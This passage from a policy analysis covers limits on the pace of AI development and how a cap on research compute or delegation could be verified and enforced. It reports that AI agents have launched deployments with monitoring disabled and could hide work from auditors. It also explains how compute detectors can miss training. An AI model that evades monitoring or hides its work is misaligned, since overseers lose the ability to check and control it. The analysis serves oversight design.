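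Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give another reason to prefer a cap where the danger is irreversible harm. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back, and it learns both by using the technology and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gives too little weight to harm or too much to gains. The regulator sets a ceiling, adjusts it as it learns more, and charges the firm nothing for scaling up below it.

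Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. A firm stays below the ceiling only when it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open, and in both cases holding back also serves society. This is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows, which matters because, as their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes, firms that disagree with a regulator have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Their proof doesn't give a number for the ceiling, and they leave open who should set it and how to enforce it.

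A third option is to let firms choose their own pace and hold them liable for any harm they cause. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans) finds that liability works better in many scenarios than restrictions set in advance. But liability gives weak protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm or leave nobody to sue it.

### What delay costs

Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth up to 2040. If a limit postponed that growth by one year, output would be lower by the same percentage in every later year until the economy caught up. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be between $180 billion and about $1.1 trillion a year.

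Lives are harder to count, but a break-even calculation helps. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 6 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 0.375 points. If nobody uses the year to make AI safer, the delay leads to just as many deaths and may not lower the risk at all. The deaths caused by delay would be easy to overlook, as with slow sodium correction.

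Safety work need not delay new capabilities. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top experts. In one scenario, an AI company moves some computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and every new capability still arrives on time. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. Gan says these figures result from judgements about risk and are not estimates.

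Taking the computing power from research on more capable models would also delay what those models could do for customers, but it can still be the smaller loss. In Gan's model, it always is when this research uses more than 64% of a company's computing power, because a small cut then causes little delay. One leading company's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73% of its spending on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers.

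### Rivalry between states

A rival that does not slow down can use up the time a limit was meant to provide. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, that the United States still has room to slow its AI research while continuing to deploy AI. Its research lead over China is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much computing power.

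Parrack estimates that a leading US company has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to the square-root rule in Gan's model, under which the US company could match the Chinese company's pace with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

The US advantage in deployment could be even larger. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units and also uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining half unit. If three US companies each had to match China's research effort, the United States would have 7.5 units left, or 15 times as much as China.

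Companies might not lose much time by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its AI agents. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Parrack calls the US lead illusory if another state could steal or copy the models.

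He considers three objections: China might pool its computing power when US companies cannot, US controls on chip exports might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The pooling objection is serious. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to match American laboratories. CSIS believes China could match training runs that use about 100,000 chips and might keep up as runs grow to 300,000 or 500,000. On Parrack's ratio, a Chinese project that pooled all the country's computing power would match any US company that held a ninth of America's. CSIS expects a leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would favour the United States. But if a speed limit kept training runs small, a rival would need fewer chips to match them.

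On chip exports, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, though smuggling would help China. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which the United States fails to close gaps in its controls and Chinese companies catch up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports a middle position, in which a country with less computing power can build competitive models but cannot deploy them as widely or try as many approaches.

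The risk of losing the lead by accident depends on how easily followers can copy the leader. Chinese companies trail by only months despite much less computing power, so the 1.9 figure may overstate how fast the United States could pull ahead again. However, *America First* argues that slowing US companies would probably also slow open models from other countries.

Parrack's case is therefore stronger for deployment than for research. It supports a temporary slowdown that the government can end quickly if export controls fail or a rival pools its chips. It gives less support to a limit lasting many years.

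### Whether to slow AI self-improvement

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, ask the narrower question of whether to slow the automation of AI research. They find the danger plausible but unproven. They cite a forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but add that shortages of computing power or data could keep progress at its present rate. If progress sped up sharply, attackers might be able to design viruses before anyone had defences, companies might lose control of their models, and one company might gain far more power than its rivals.

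They would not slow anything yet. They recommend preparing now with measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small, such as more disclosure about automated research and better technology for verifying what companies do. Like Leicht, they fear crude measures adopted in a hurry, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive the rest of the economy of computing power.

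If a slowdown became necessary, Fist and Khan would combine the thresholds for risky research described earlier with incentives for companies to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences such as software repairs, and practical tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think AI could then spread through the economy faster than it does today. This would avoid much of the loss from delay, if companies could use those resources well elsewhere.

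One of the plan's seven goals is to extend the US lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks. A commenter on the article objects that this could mean speeding up the research that the plan is supposed to restrain. The US can extend its lead and still restrain that research if the lead comes from chips and security, as Parrack proposes, but not if it comes from more capable models.

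### What should move the number

A designer can calculate the maximum speed that each purpose of the limit allows and start from the lowest. Suppose a company's reviewers could keep up if AI's share of the work rose by 24 percentage points a year. Each point displaces 1% of the company's staff, and the company can retrain and place 5% of its staff a year, so the limit would start at 5 points a year. But if paying the displaced staff directly would cost less than giving up the other 19 points, the company should pay them and raise the limit to the 24 points its reviewers can handle. The considerations below would then adjust the figure.

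| Consideration | Go slower if | Go faster if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Skills and institutions disappear as AI takes over | People can switch the AI off and carry on |
| Learning | Harm takes time to appear, however much people use AI | People learn about the dangers mainly through use |
| Use of the time | Safety or security work is under way and needs longer | Nobody has a plan for the extra months |
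| Workers | Few can change jobs quickly or borrow | The government can find and pay those who lose out |
| Activity that the limit slows | Research on more capable models | Medical and other beneficial uses of existing models |
| Main source of risk | Each step up in capability | Each month spent at the present level |
| Rivals | They would slow down too, or lack the chips to catch up | They are close behind and can pool chips or copy models |

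## Verifying and enforcing a cap on delegation

A limit that nobody can check restrains only the companies that would have kept to it anyway. The most detailed plan for checking limits on AI covers computing power. In November 2026 Lifland proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses, and that independent auditors verify the reports. A week later Larsen and Dean published a method for doing this, along with the 15% cap on research compute, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

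Like most pacing proposals, the plan does not limit how much of the research AI does, but the same records could support a direct limit on delegation.

### From single jobs to a published share

The company first logs every job that runs on its AI chips, and the chip-hours it used, in one database. Each entry includes details that help an auditor work out what the job was for. For a research job, these include its owner, the code and the datasets. For a customer's request, they include the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange is later used for training.

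Research entries also name any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job launched. If each entry recorded who approved the job as well, a regulator could add up the compute that agents commit without a person's approval, which is the measure suggested earlier for a cap on delegation.

Chips differ in power, so the company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion rate can determine whether a company meets the cap. Suppose research takes 100,000 hours on a new chip, and everything else takes 1 million hours on H100s. Research takes 13% of the total if an hour on the new chip counts as 1.5 H100-hours, and 17% if it counts as 2. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their rates, but it would be safer for an outside body to set them.

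Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs. Work on capabilities includes experimenting on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI agents to support either. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle, for example because chips were broken or newly installed.

The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after it moves most of its research compute to other uses.

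| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities work, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. A company under a 15% cap would have to move another 5 points.

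The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Reporting this often addresses Leicht's worry that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see went where the company says it did, and that the company has no other compute in use. The second task requires an inventory. If a company owns 100,000 identical chips, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the remaining 2.4 million were either idle or unrecorded, and the auditor has to find out which.

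### What an error of 6% would mean

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. In their summary of those measures, they don't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, and the size of the error depends heavily on that.

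| If the error is 6% of | True research share could reach, when a company reports 15% | Highest reported share that guarantees a true share of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 21% | 9% |
| The reported research compute | 15.9% | 14.1% |

A regulator should plan for the first reading until auditors have shown that the second is correct. Even under the first reading, the cap would achieve most of its purpose. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, cutting research from 64% of compute to 21% would reduce its pace to 57% of its original level, compared with 48% if the true share were 15%. But the same six-point error would matter more under a tighter cap. With a 5% cap, true use could be 11%, more than double the limit.

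The error affects a rate-of-change limit differently. If a company understates its research compute by 6 points in every report, the error cancels out when a regulator compares one report with the next. But if each report can be off by up to 6 points in either direction, two identical reports could conceal a rise of 12 points.

The 6% figure is a forecast for a system nobody has built. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

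### Compute outside the count and work in the wrong category

Leicht observes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but also seem fairly easy to game. The two main weaknesses are uncounted compute and capabilities work that the company misclassifies.

Both can happen without the company's leaders lying. Larsen and Dean warn that pressure to meet a target can distort the figures without explicit deception, and that staff might hide work from their own managers. AI agents could also hide work. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that each report state explicitly that the company is not doing either of these things. Executives who could face penalties for a false statement would have a reason to investigate first.

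Random checks would help detect misclassified work. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute from those the company says do not make AI more capable. If a tenth of that compute is misclassified, the audit formula given earlier gives a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one misclassified project. If only 2% is misclassified, the chance is about 45% for one report but close to 100% over a year of reports. The checks work only if a reader can recognise a misclassified project from its description, and they cannot reveal compute that never entered the database.

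Sensors could provide evidence that does not depend on the company's log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. A detector trained on permitted work, in this case idling and running a finished model, flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

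If that false alarm rate held in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the detectors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need a way to combine their signals. The detector also separates training from running a model, but a cap on research requires separating research from other work, and research agents run finished models just as customers do. If the recording of permitted work is corrupt, the detector can miss training without raising any alarm.

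David (in Somerville), who stresses that he is not an expert, considers the technical tools for verification not yet ready to use in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Accounting rules can also discourage useful work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want standards that are hard to game but do not penalise companies for reducing risk. Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities work is harder to game than a narrow one, but it counts safety research towards the cap if that research also makes a model more capable. A company near its limit therefore has a reason to drop such research. A narrower definition would protect it but make it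 easier to misclassify capabilities work.

### Why a waiting period needs the same checks

A waiting period is a simple rule, just a number of days, but verifying it requires knowing whether the company is already using the model for research. The date on which the model finished training does not show this.

Lifland argues that to enforce a 60-day wait, an auditor has to know that no internal research job runs the new model. That requires a record of which model each job uses, a way to tell internal use from customer use, and an account of all the company's compute. Enforcing a research cap requires almost the same records, and in both cases the auditor has to look for undeclared compute.

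The auditor also has to tell permitted work from forbidden work, such as whether a job that uses the new model is a safety test or an experiment for the next model. Converting between chips matters less than under a cap, because a single forbidden job breaks the rule whatever chip it runs on.

elifland and romeo also consider a version based on capability, in which researchers may use only models no more capable than those the company had trained some months earlier. The auditor would then need a reliable test of capability as well as the compute records.

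Lifland thinks nearly all plans for pacing need these checks, even those that only require safeguards, because a company might not apply the safeguards on compute that nobody monitors. Blunter rules are easier to enforce. For example, the plan by Lifland and colleagues could impose a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models and none for research. An auditor would still have to look for undeclared compute but would not have to judge which research counts.

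### Who can look inside a company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Anthropic considers some information about its compute too commercially sensitive to publish, so it lets evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

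Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, so an evaluator could instead confirm in private that a company's research share is below 15%. This could reconcile a compute cap with commercial secrecy, but rival companies and the public would have to trust the evaluator. Larsen and Dean want public figures partly so that competitors can see that a company is slowing down and feel able to follow.

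Experience so far shows that what outside assessors can check and report depends heavily on their terms of access. For its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they relied on redacted evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and told METR that it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of the compute allocated to safety, the kind of check a compute cap would depend on, was dropped partway through the assessment.

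Access also remains largely voluntary. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not have the force of law. Amodei wants legislation to require both audits and embedded evaluators.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a federal reporting standard as a first step. A task force at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would decide what companies have to disclose about the work, review and decisions they hand to AI. Companies would report confidentially to the government or include the information in the safety reports that state laws already require. The information would include any case where an AI agent made a decision the company had reserved for people. Outside assessors would check the reports.

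This standard would cover delegation more directly than a compute report does, but companies would have to follow it only if a law or contract required them to. Pistillo and colleagues point to a stronger system in US clinical laboratories, which must process test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

### Who could impose a penalty today

No authority can currently fine a company just for spending more than 15% of its compute on research or for handing too many decisions to AI, because no law sets either cap. A company could make itself liable by promising to stay within such a cap.

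California's SB 53, passed in 2025, provides the clearest route to enforcement. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about following it. Larsen and Dean suggest putting the compute disclosures in this framework at first, then moving them to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

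The route has three weaknesses. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it could raise the cap when the cap became inconvenient. The law also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover many disputes about how to classify research. Finally, the penalty is small. If a company spent $10 billion a year on compute and understated research's share by 6 percentage points, it would underreport research by $600 million. If each of its 26 reports counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $26 million.

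Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these fines are for breaches of the EU AI Act, which doesn't cap research compute or delegation.

In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over AI, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give such powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. These powers might stop a dangerous system quickly, but they are too drastic for a company that uses 17% of its compute on research when its cap is 15%. For a small breach like this, a regulator could subtract the excess from the next period's allowance, leaving the company with 13%.

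### Spending caps on a single agent

Limits on the total are much easier to enforce for a single AI agent. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a service that sits between a customer's software and the companies that supply its AI models. The customer sets a dollar budget for a given period. The service estimates the cost of each request from the amount of text and the model's price, and adds it to a running total. Once the total reaches the budget, the service blocks further requests until the period ends.

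The automatic stop can let spending exceed the budget, because the service records a request's cost only after the request is complete. Suppose an agent has spent $99.50 of a $100 budget and sends 50 requests at once, each costing 40 cents. All 50 may go through, taking the total to $119.50. A designer can allow for this by setting the budget slightly below the true limit.

Customers can set a budget for each agent and a shared budget that caps the agents' combined total. The service blocks a request if either budget has run out.

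These budgets limit spending directly and delegation only indirectly. When the main model's budget runs out, a customer can have the service switch to a cheaper model instead of blocking requests, so the agent keeps working. To cap delegation, the customer would have to count the decisions an agent makes without approval and require a person to take over when the count reaches a set limit.

### An account for a whole economy

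The spending cap works because one customer holds the account, every cost is in dollars and every request passes through the same meter. Delegation to AI across an economy has no single account holder, common unit or shared meter.

A national account would first need a rule for whose delegation counts. Suppose a bank hands 10,000 loan decisions to a contractor that uses AI. The national total would be 20,000 if both firms reported them and zero if each left the reporting to the other. A law could assign each decision to the organisation in whose name it is made, in this case the bank, and require contractors to supply the data. The law would also have to combine the figures of related companies, so that a firm could not gain a second allowance by splitting, and count the decisions that employees delegate through personal AI accounts. France's register of workers' radiation doses shows that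 a state can track one total across several employers, but each dose belongs to one worker, whereas a delegated decision may involve a bank, a contractor and an AI supplier.

The account would also need a unit, and probably a separate one for each function, since loan decisions and court sentences can't simply be added together. Every organisation would have to apply the same definition of a delegated decision. For example, if AI ranks ten job applicants and a manager hires the first, the definition would have to specify whether AI made the choice. Spending on AI would be a simpler unit, but the limit would have to fall as AI became cheaper.

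Finally, a cap on delegation requires a way to measure it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies hold the amounts needed for the most advanced AI. This makes these companies' research easier to monitor than everyday use of AI. AI suppliers could report how much each industry uses their models, but the figures would omit models that firms download and run on their own machines. The figures also would not show whether AI made a decision or only helped a person to make it. Finding that out would require organisations to record who decided each case and inspectors to check a sample of the records.

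A statistical agency could instead survey organisations, but it would struggle to enforce a low limit on the rate of change. Suppose it asks 2,000 randomly chosen offices whether AI makes most of their routine decisions, and 40% say yes. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, and about 3 points for the change between two such surveys, so the agency could not check a limit of 2 points a year. To measure the change to within half a point, it would have to survey about 74,000 offices each time. The results would also arrive after the delegation had happened, so the agency could not use them to block the next transfer as a spending cap blocks the next request.

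Industries that already have a regulator are closer to meeting all three requirements. A banking regulator has a list of the banks, can define a loan decision and can demand the records. It can also order a bank to stop delegating, which a statistical office cannot do.
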